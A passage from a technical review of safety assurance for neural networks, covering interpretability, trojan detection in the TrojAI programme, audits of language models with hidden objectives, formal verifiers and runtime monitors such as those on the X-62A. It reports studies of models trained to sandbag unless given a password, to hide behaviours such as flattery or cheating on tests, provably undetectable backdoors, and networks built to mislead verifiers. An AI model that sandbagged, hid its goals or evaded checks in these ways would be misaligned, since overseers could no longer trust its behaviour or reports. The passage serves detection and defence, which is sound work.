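The advantage of a dictionary is that it might contain a concept nobody thought to probe for. But its "sticker" entry would be the same for network A as for network B. And if none of the images used to build the dictionary showed a sticker, *h*2 would always be 0 and the autoencoder could not learn the entry.

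In an intervention, an engineer changes an activation and observes the output. If the engineer takes an image of an obstacle without a sticker and sets *h*2 to 1, network A still outputs 1, but network B's output drops to 0. This is direct evidence that B uses *h*2, although the engineer had to suspect that unit before testing it.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose a third network records the sticker twice, in *h*2 and *h*3, and computes *y* = *h*1 − max(*h*2, *h*3). For an obstacle with a sticker, setting *h*2 to 0 leaves *h*3 at 1, so the truck still doesn't brake. Setting both units to 0 restores braking, so the engineer would be wrong to conclude from the first test that *h*2 is irrelevant. Interventions can also force a combination of activations that no real image would produce, and the result may then have little to do with how the truck behaves.

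| Method | Strongest claim it can support | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | These parts of this input influenced this output | The network relies on the same things for other inputs |
| Probe | The activations contain information about this concept | The network uses that information |
| Feature dictionary | This direction is active for inputs of this kind | The dictionary lists everything the network represents |
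| Intervention | Changing this activation changes the output in the cases tested | An activation that has no effect when changed alone plays no part |

### Explanations in a medical safety case

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) examined how such evidence fits into a safety case, using the example of a system that advises clinicians when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations are valuable in the argument but are not enough to assure safety.

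If attribution showed that a clinical system's advice depended mainly on a patient's breathing and oxygen levels, clinicians could confirm that these are sensible things to depend on. The system could still weigh them badly, and clinicians would not learn from the explanation how often its advice was wrong. Attribution would probably be more useful if it showed that the advice depended on which ward the patient was in, because the developers would then have found a fault that a good test score could hide.

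Evidence from systems in use is scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical mechanisms for responsible AI. Explainability appeared in work on safety assurance, compliance and debugging. Many of the studies proposed prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings.

### Checking the methods against known answers

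An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong, so researchers test explanation methods in cases where they already know the answer. Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever it has learned, and compared the saliency maps from before and after. Some popular methods produced almost the same map both times. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects in the image, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

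Korznikov and colleagues ran similar checks on feature dictionaries. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. This is a serious weakness in a search for backdoors, because an attacker will normally choose a trigger that rarely occurs by chance.

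They then trained dictionaries on the activations of real language models and forced parts of some dictionaries to stay random or nearly random. On a test of how easily a language model could explain the entries, these restricted dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of making targeted changes to a model's knowledge, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. One restriction kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which still allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. The trained dictionaries may therefore have learned something real, but a good score on these tests doesn't establish this.

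Repeatability is another problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of entries match when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. An assessor could reasonably ask whether a "sticker" entry would reappear in a second run. The paper also cites work in which probes built on dictionary entries did worse than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, when data were scarce, labels were unreliable or inputs had shifted.

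### Hunting for planted trojans

A safety engineer mostly wants to know whether these methods find defects. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier and tested whether interpretability tools could help people discover them. Attribution methods often failed even on images that contained the trigger.

A competition in 2024 used the 12 backdoors and added four secret ones. Entrants had to reconstruct each trigger as a picture, and 100 people then tried to identify it from eight options. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the entry with the second-highest average score. Using its pictures, 92% of people identified a clownfish and 88% a sandwich, but only 5% identified elephant skin and 3% an apple. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, so some of the reconstructions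 misled people.

That report covers TrojAI, a much larger programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its evaluators trained some networks with trojans, the programme's word for backdoors, and some without. They released some of these networks for practice and kept the rest on government servers for testing. Teams could not see the test networks. They submitted software that estimated the probability that each one had a trojan.

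The programme's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned network above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. It worked best on smaller networks and when the team had known examples to learn from. Trigger inversion works backwards from the network's behaviour. For the truck, the software would start with a random patch and repeatedly adjust it, using the network's internal calculations, until the patch made the network miss as many obstacles as possible. A small patch that worked on almost every image would suggest a trojan. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition.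 The table gives some of its results.

| Networks under test | Highest AUC | Other teams' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.61 |
| Text sentiment classifiers, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | Not given |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 | Not given |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores on language models depended on how the evaluators built the trojans. Each trigger made the model produce a fixed piece of text. One winning method, BAIT, tried each possible first word and checked whether the model then strongly preferred one particular continuation. It would have much less to detect if the trigger changed the model's attitude or judgement instead. BAIT also ran on closed models through a supplier's interface, so its success doesn't show that access to weights helps.

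Every trigger in that test also had to work more than 95% of the time, but an attacker with many chances to use a trigger may not need one that reliable. When evaluators tried the top four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. In a similar experiment on question-answering models, AUC typically fell by less than 0.05, so less reliable triggers do not always make trojans much harder to detect.

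Detectors also tended to work best on the test they were built for. One team's software did well on image classifiers from the February 2021 round but poorly on those from two earlier rounds. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked when the network design changed but were extremely sensitive to details such as how long the network had been trained.

False alarms persisted throughout the programme. Clean networks learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these shortcuts can resemble trojans. In object detectors, software could find patches that fooled a clean network more than half the time, while its reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time. A clean network flagged in this way is a false alarm to an investigator looking for sabotage, but a patch that hides workers from the detector is a hazard to the quarry's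 safety engineer whether or not anyone planted it.

A detector's false alarm rate depends on where the user sets the threshold, so the AUC alone does not give it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In one of TrojAI's image sets, half of the 288 networks had trojans, and with that mix 90% of the flagged networks would have one. If one network in 1,000 on the market has a trojan, fewer than one in 100 flagged networks will. A flag on its own is weak evidence of a trojan, but the detector may still be useful for choosing which networks to investigate.

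The evaluators also trained probes on 40 of the programme's language models to distinguish texts with the trigger from texts without it. The best AUC across each model's layers averaged 0.935. Probes can easily mislead, however, and these already did well at the model's input, before any processing, because they could recognise the last word of the trigger. As a control, the evaluators added that word to the clean texts too. Performance at the input fell to chance but was high again by about the fourth layer, which is much better evidence that the model had registered the full trigger. The evaluators still needed to know the trigger to train the probes.

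Sparse autoencoders, which don't require that knowledge, were less successful. The evaluators built dictionaries of 16,384 entries for every layer of one clean model and one that reacted to the word "playfully". They compared which entries were active on neutral words, such as a year, in texts with and without the trigger. The same differences appeared with a harmless decoy word, "talkative", so the evaluators could not conclude that the dictionaries had captured the trojan. They tested only one pair of models and suggest using more knowledge of the trojan during training.

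### Blind audits of language models

Other experiments test people or AI agents who can choose among several methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a blind audit by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a language model had a hidden objective. The audit used only that one model, so it does not show how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none.

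In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models. Two were designed to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were normal. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models without retraining any model. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal models.

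The first team had trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked natural. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of these models that tests of its outputs had missed. But the first team had also given models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off false alarms.

In a second phase, the investigators could retrain the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes improved other models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. Retraining on correct examples may therefore work better for removing this behaviour than for detecting it. With one team of investigators and so few models, the experiment can't provide reliable detection rates.

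In AuditBench, a larger study, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

A guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside its usual chat format, and it needed no access to the target's internals.

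Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points when that training was stronger. In one case, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, compared with one run without them. It found the bias in 15 runs with the best tool that did not use internal access.

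Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tools. A dictionary entry pointed fairly directly to a model's habit of cheating on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed it. A tool's value therefore depends partly on who uses it, and more capable agents might do better. The scoring was generous, since one correct guess in ten counted as success and every model had a fault, so the agent could not wrongly report a fault in a sound model.

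Internal access gave the clearest advantage in the sandbagging experiment, where the models' answers had been made to look natural. On AuditBench, a varied set of prompts could reveal many of the hidden behaviours. Neither result necessarily applies to accidental faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find natural ones.

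### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may improve these results, but only up to a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

Their first construction works on any classifier, and testing the classifier's inputs and outputs does not reveal it. It relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The supplier adds a mechanism to the network that checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. To trigger the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature. Even a tester who intercepted one attack could not construct another, because each input needs its own signature. The network must receive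 the hidden details exactly, so this method probably suits an attacker who can alter digital images better than one who places stickers on physical objects.

An inspector who can read the weights might notice the added mechanism. The second construction hides the backdoor from that inspector too, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of network built on randomly chosen features. The supplier uses the agreed training method and clean data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, and the inspector sees what look like ordinary random numbers.

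The proof that this backdoor is undetectable has four assumptions:

- The supplier is malicious and controls the random numbers used in training.
- The inspector's computing time is limited, growing no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network.
- Certain mathematical problems, including some that modern cryptography relies on, are as hard as experts believe.
- The network is one of the two kinds covered by the proof.

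A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), extends the idea to networks whose supplier has deliberately scrambled their workings.

TrojAI's successes are consistent with the theorem, because its trojans were made with methods that can leave detectable traces. The theorem also does not cover accidental faults, which are not designed to be hidden. But if its assumptions hold, no practical tool can certify every network from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors.

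A customer can still reduce the risk without finding the backdoor. Adding random noise to inputs during operation can disable it, provided the customer knows how large the attacker's changes could be. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest verifying the training. The customer would supply the random numbers, and the supplier would prove mathematically that it had run the agreed procedure. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, and it is much harder to arrange if the customer also depends on the supplier to choose the procedure.

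## Mathematical proofs about network behaviour

Tests and most inspection methods depend on the inputs somebody chooses to try. A neural network verifier, a program that analyses a network mathematically, can cover infinitely many inputs at once. An engineer gives it a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. The verifier returns a proof that the property holds for every input in the set, a counterexample, or no answer, usually because it ran out of time.

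*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Soundness matters more for a safety case, because an unsound verifier can "prove" that a dangerous network is safe.

### Bounds and cases on the three-unit network

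The three-unit network that failed despite full neuron coverage can show how a verifier works. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to check is that the output *y* is at least 0.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. Units *h*1 and *h*2 equal the two inputs, so each lies between 0 and 1. Unit *h*3 is *x*1 + *x*2 − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Since *y* = *h*1 + *h*2 − 1.5 × *h*3, its lower bound is 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and its upper bound is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The result is inconclusive because this range includes negative numbers. The bounds on *y* are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for the relationship between the units. Unit *h*3 can reach 1 only when both inputs are 1, in which case *h*1 and *h*2 are also 1.

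The verifier can do better by considering two cases.

- If *h*3 is inactive, *x*1 + *x*2 is at most 1 and *h*3 is 0. Then *y* = *x*1 + *x*2, which is at least 0.
- If *h*3 is active, *x*1 + *x*2 is at least 1 and *y* = (*x*1 + *x*2) − 1.5 × (*x*1 + *x*2 − 1) = 1.5 − 0.5 × (*x*1 + *x*2). The inputs add up to at most 2, so *y* is at least 0.5.

Every permitted input falls into one of these cases, so the property holds. If the inputs could go up to 2, the second formula would fall to −0.5 at (2, 2), and the verifier would return that point as a counterexample.

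A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the units. Cutting both inputs' ranges into quarters gives 16 small squares, and interval arithmetic alone then proves that *y* is at least 0 in all of them. With five inputs, the same cuts would give a manageable 1,024 boxes, but an image has thousands of inputs. Splitting on units also scales badly, because *n* units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. The best current tools calculate tighter bounds that account for some of the dependencies between units, and split only where those bounds are inconclusive.

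### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with a neural network, and later with 45 smaller networks to speed up lookups. Together the 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes.

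Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 units across six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

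Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the simulations could not rule out bad advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
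| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 for each | Proved for all |

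One of these proofs took 50 hours. Reluplex needed far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases because, after it split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined the states of all the others. The counterexample in the sixth row confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulation had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

These were strong results for 2017, when other dedicated tools could handle only very small networks. They show what advice the networks give, but not that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. That would also require a proof about how the two aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later. They also acknowledged that Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, so they could not guarantee that it was sound.

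### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu checks, each within a time limit of about two minutes. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

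The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, resolved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The share falls to 91% without the 1,080 checks from one set of tiny sentence classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters each. The table gives the winner's results on some of the other sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not answered |
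|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition, with camera movement | 466,000–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In every row except ACAS Xu and the camera movements, the property is that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on the network's size and type and on how much the inputs may vary. Some of the VGG-16 checks, for example, changed only one pixel. The transformer set is hard by design, because its creators removed most images that a simple method could verify or that an attack could use to fool the network.

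The traffic sign row should worry a safety engineer most. Small changes to the pixels could alter a network's answer in 36 of 45 checks, and no tool proved any network robust around any of the chosen images.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but they may have to accept lower accuracy. One set in the competition contains such networks for small colour photographs. The standard network tested with changes of up to 2/255 of the range in every pixel classifies 84% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove it correct and robust on 66%. The standard network tested with changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove it correct and robust on 35%.

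### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. α,β-CROWN gave one, in a set with deliberately well-hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

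These counts probably miss some false proofs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports a proof usually gives no steps to check. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the counterexample if it is valid. If no tool finds one, a false proof can pass unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT had given ten wrong answers on other sets, and the organisers could not tell whether its 200 proofs were a real advance or the result of a bug.

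The organisers' long-term goal is to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would help a safety case considerably, because engineers would need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. Without such proofs, they have to justify trusting the verifier, which a later section discusses under tool qualification.

### Offering proofs to a regulator

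To get certification credit for a proof, meaning that the authority accepts it as evidence, a developer has to link it to one of the authority's objectives. EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated how to do this in a joint project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project dealt with the agency's objectives for the stability of learning algorithms and trained models. It ended with a report in April 2023, and EASA later said that it had identified formal methods as an efficient means of meeting certification objectives.

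The project's example was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last, based on sensor readings. Collins also supplied three networks of this kind to the competition, with three types of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5–40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5–20%.
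- Range: if the readings lie within given limits, so does the estimate.

Seven tools answered all 62 checks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. The last two types of check are closer to real engineering requirements than a limit on pixel changes, because an engineer who understands wear can say whether the estimate should rise or fall. The networks are also small enough to verify fully. But the first two types apply only around readings picked from a test set, so even a complete set of proofs would leave gaps between those readings.

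Collins has also worked on closing such gaps. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to bound a network's error on new inputs by proof instead of statistics. Such a proof still needs some assumption about the correct outputs for unlabelled inputs.

ForMuLA is good evidence that a regulator will consider proofs, but it produced a report rather than an approved product. It also dealt with a maintenance estimate, which is much easier to prove things about than a system that has to find people in camera images.

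### Small changes, and the wrong property

For the quarry truck, a typical robustness proof would cover one image of an obstacle and every image that differs from it by at most 1/255 in each pixel. Rain or dust changes pixels far more than that. So does a change in posture, which means a proof about an image of a worker standing up would not cover an image of the worker lying down.

The proved region can be very small. For the indoor recognition networks in the competition, the property allows the camera to move by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. If the truck travels at 10 metres a second and its camera takes ten images a second, it moves a metre between images, which is 100,000 times as far.

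Engineers can describe larger changes to an image by putting an image generator, itself a neural network, in front of the network under test. The verifier works with the few numbers that control the generator. In a competition, nine tools resolved all 60 checks on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs were the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so if it cannot draw rain realistically, the proof doesn't cover real rain.

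Proof could be more useful against the yellow sticker. An engineer could define the input set as one image of an obstacle in which a sticker-sized square may take any colours. A proof for that set would rule out every sticker in that position as a trigger, without anyone having to guess what the trigger looks like. Such a proof would probably be hard to obtain because so many pixels vary over their full range, and the engineer would need another one for each position and each image.

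A correct proof gives false assurance if the property it proves is wrong. In the ACAS Xu study, 35 networks violated the second property in the table, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the mistake was in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may not immediately favour "clear of conflict", even when the intruder is far away. Such a mistake is harder to notice when the proof succeeds. For example, if a labeller overlooked a half-hidden worker, a proof of robustness around that image would guarantee that the network fails to detect the worker in every similar image.

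### The proved network and the deployed one

Most proofs are about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. An actual computer rounds after each step, so its results depend on the precision and order of the calculation. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, with rounding downwards, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because double precision cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

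A malicious supplier can exploit this. Suppose the supplier adds a unit that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ to the three-unit network, and makes the network subtract 5 from *y* whenever that unit is 0. In exact arithmetic the unit is always 1, so the proof that *y* is at least 0 still holds. On a computer that evaluates the unit as 0, *y* is negative for every permitted input.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it would still be analysing the ideal network rather than the one that runs on the computer.

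The attack requires a supplier who knows a good deal about the customer's computer. Without an attacker, rounding errors are usually small, and engineers can allow for them by proving a margin, for instance that *y* is at least 0.01. The three-unit network would fail that check, because its output at (0, 0) is exactly 0. A margin doesn't cover deliberate changes to the network, so if the truck stores the network's weights at lower precision, as the car in the AMLAS example does, engineers need to verify that version.

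Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. In earlier years, its tolerance for small errors meant that a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The organisers now check each counterexample with a fixed version of the software, but they acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems.

Szász and colleagues argue that the deployed network is computationally much harder to verify than the ideal one, and they know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies at random. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point, as a possible alternative because developers can bound the rounding error and include that bound in the proof.

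## Monitors and backups during operation

None of the methods described so far can show that the quarry truck's network will detect every obstacle. Engineers can still use such a network if a simpler backup is ready to take over when it goes wrong, an arrangement called runtime assurance. A monitor checks the system while it runs, a switching rule determines when to intervene, and the backup, which engineers have verified by conventional methods, then takes control.

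In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the 1998 Simplex architecture, which one of its inventors, Lui Sha, later described as "using simplicity to control complexity". The Boeing 777 has a version with no learned parts. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the aircraft runs a complex main controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747, and stays within the simpler design's limits.

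### One emergency stop

Suppose the truck's network controls its speed and steering, while a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. The truck is travelling at 10 metres a second and must never come within 4 metres of an obstacle. The network fails to detect a van parked in the road.

1. The scanner takes ten readings a second, and the monitor compares each one with a trigger distance. It waits for two short readings in a row, so that one speck of dust can't stop the truck. This takes up to 0.2 seconds.
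2. The monitor makes the switch disconnect the network and connect a simple braking program, which takes 0.1 seconds.
3. Pressure builds in the brakes for 0.5 seconds. The truck has now travelled 8 metres since it passed the trigger distance.
4. The truck slows at 2.5 metres per second squared and stops after another 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 20 metres.
5. When the van has gone and the road is clear for 50 metres, the monitor returns control to the network.

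The trigger distance therefore has to be 8 + 20 + 4 = 32 metres. If the road is wet and the truck can slow at only 1.5 metres per second squared, braking takes 33 metres instead of 20, and the truck would hit the van even though the monitor, switch and braking program all worked as designed.

The claim in the safety case is now that the monitor will detect an obstacle in time and the braking program will stop the truck at least 4 metres away, whatever the network does, so it no longer depends on the network finding obstacles. The earlier collision calculation allowed the backup to fail once in every 100 times the truck needed it, because the network caught most obstacles first. If the safety case does not rely on the network to catch any obstacles, the backup may fail only once in 100,000 encounters.

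Nagarajan and colleagues apply the same principle to assurance levels. If an aircraft function needs level A, the parts that protect against its failure need level A too. The standard of proof stays the same, but it applies to parts with traceable requirements and code that engineers can read.

### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that its developers did not build to accepted aviation practices, including machine learning and off-the-shelf software.

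ASTM requires four assured parts around this function. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values. The other three are a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, which do the jobs of the truck's monitor, switch and braking program. Designers have to set two limits, which correspond to the truck's 4 and 32 metres. Crossing the trigger threshold starts a recovery, and crossing the outer bound counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. Designers also have to account for every delay between the sensor's reading and the end of the recovery.

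The system may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. If dust reduced the range of the truck's scanner to 25 metres, for example, the truck would have to slow to about 8.4 metres a second to stay within these conditions.

ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the machine learning component and its backup. Both recommendations deserve more weight, because operators will be tempted to disable a monitor that keeps interrupting them.

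ASTM's first example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, where the pilot is the unassured function. If a crash into the ground is imminent, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. Runtime assurance suits this case well because the hazard is easy to define.

ASTM also wants developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with little further approval work. This would be valuable for networks, which developers retrain often. But a new version can make the aircraft approach its limits more often or more abruptly, so developers still need to check that the timing assumptions hold.

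### Learned agents in a modified F-16

The best-known trial of this approach used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights in December 2022 in which AI agents trained in simulation flew the aircraft against simulated opponents. The learned component controlled the flight path. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) describes a programme of 21 flights by September 2023, run by the Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA. The programme ended with mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

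The agents operated within a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits and was first proven in the late 1990s, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The limits also keep experiments well within the aircraft's capabilities. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) notes that this leaves the safety pilot room to recover. The team separately trained and tested the agents to avoid collisions and obey combat training rules. It did this "in advance of formal verification methods" for such agents, according to the programme update that DefenseScoop quotes.

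This protection let the team change the agents quickly. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained them daily, updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. They changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. An official told AFRL that the safety trips let the team fly updated agents within hours without airworthiness problems. Clearance to fly apparently depended more on the trips, which stayed the same, than on each new agent. AFRL does not describe what checks an agent had to pass before flying.

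In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force that safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but Kohler doesn't say how often the automatic trips intervened. Even if they never did, 21 flights without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 13% per flight, and only if the software stayed the same throughout. The flights are much better evidence for the safety trips than for the agents.

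Later tests have been more demanding. In September 2024 the X-62A flew with a safety filter that smoothly blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching between them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points, including deliberate attempts to break the limits, although a human was flying.

A test pilot's 2025 paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among what VISTA lacked. The Air Force has since addressed the lack of real sensors. In April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight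 flights, but the company built the agent and does not mention failed attempts.

DARPA (2026) has moved on to standard F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Its programme manager said many hard questions remain about the trustworthiness of combat AI. The programme shows that unproven agents can be tested safely in a well-protected aircraft, but not that they are ready for service. In service, they would have to meet the defence approval rules covered later and would often fly with no test pilot aboard.

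### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The truck's scanner checks for obstacles directly. Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's inputs resemble those it was trained on, because its test results may not apply to other inputs.

A range check is often sufficient for simple measurements. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an aircraft controller that took the time since an engagement began as an input. In flight tests the controller ran continuously while a human switched its authority on and off, so the elapsed time soon exceeded any value in training and the controller behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had added nothing useful. A check like the one ASTM assigns to the input manager could have caught the problem.

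A monitor can also measure the operating conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose calculating confidence in a parking system's object detector from conditions such as light, rain and fog. They refine the ODD's limits using simulation results. The published rules conflict, although a reviewer can find such a mistake by reading them. In one set of conditions, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another accepts speeds above about 57 km/h if there is little rain.

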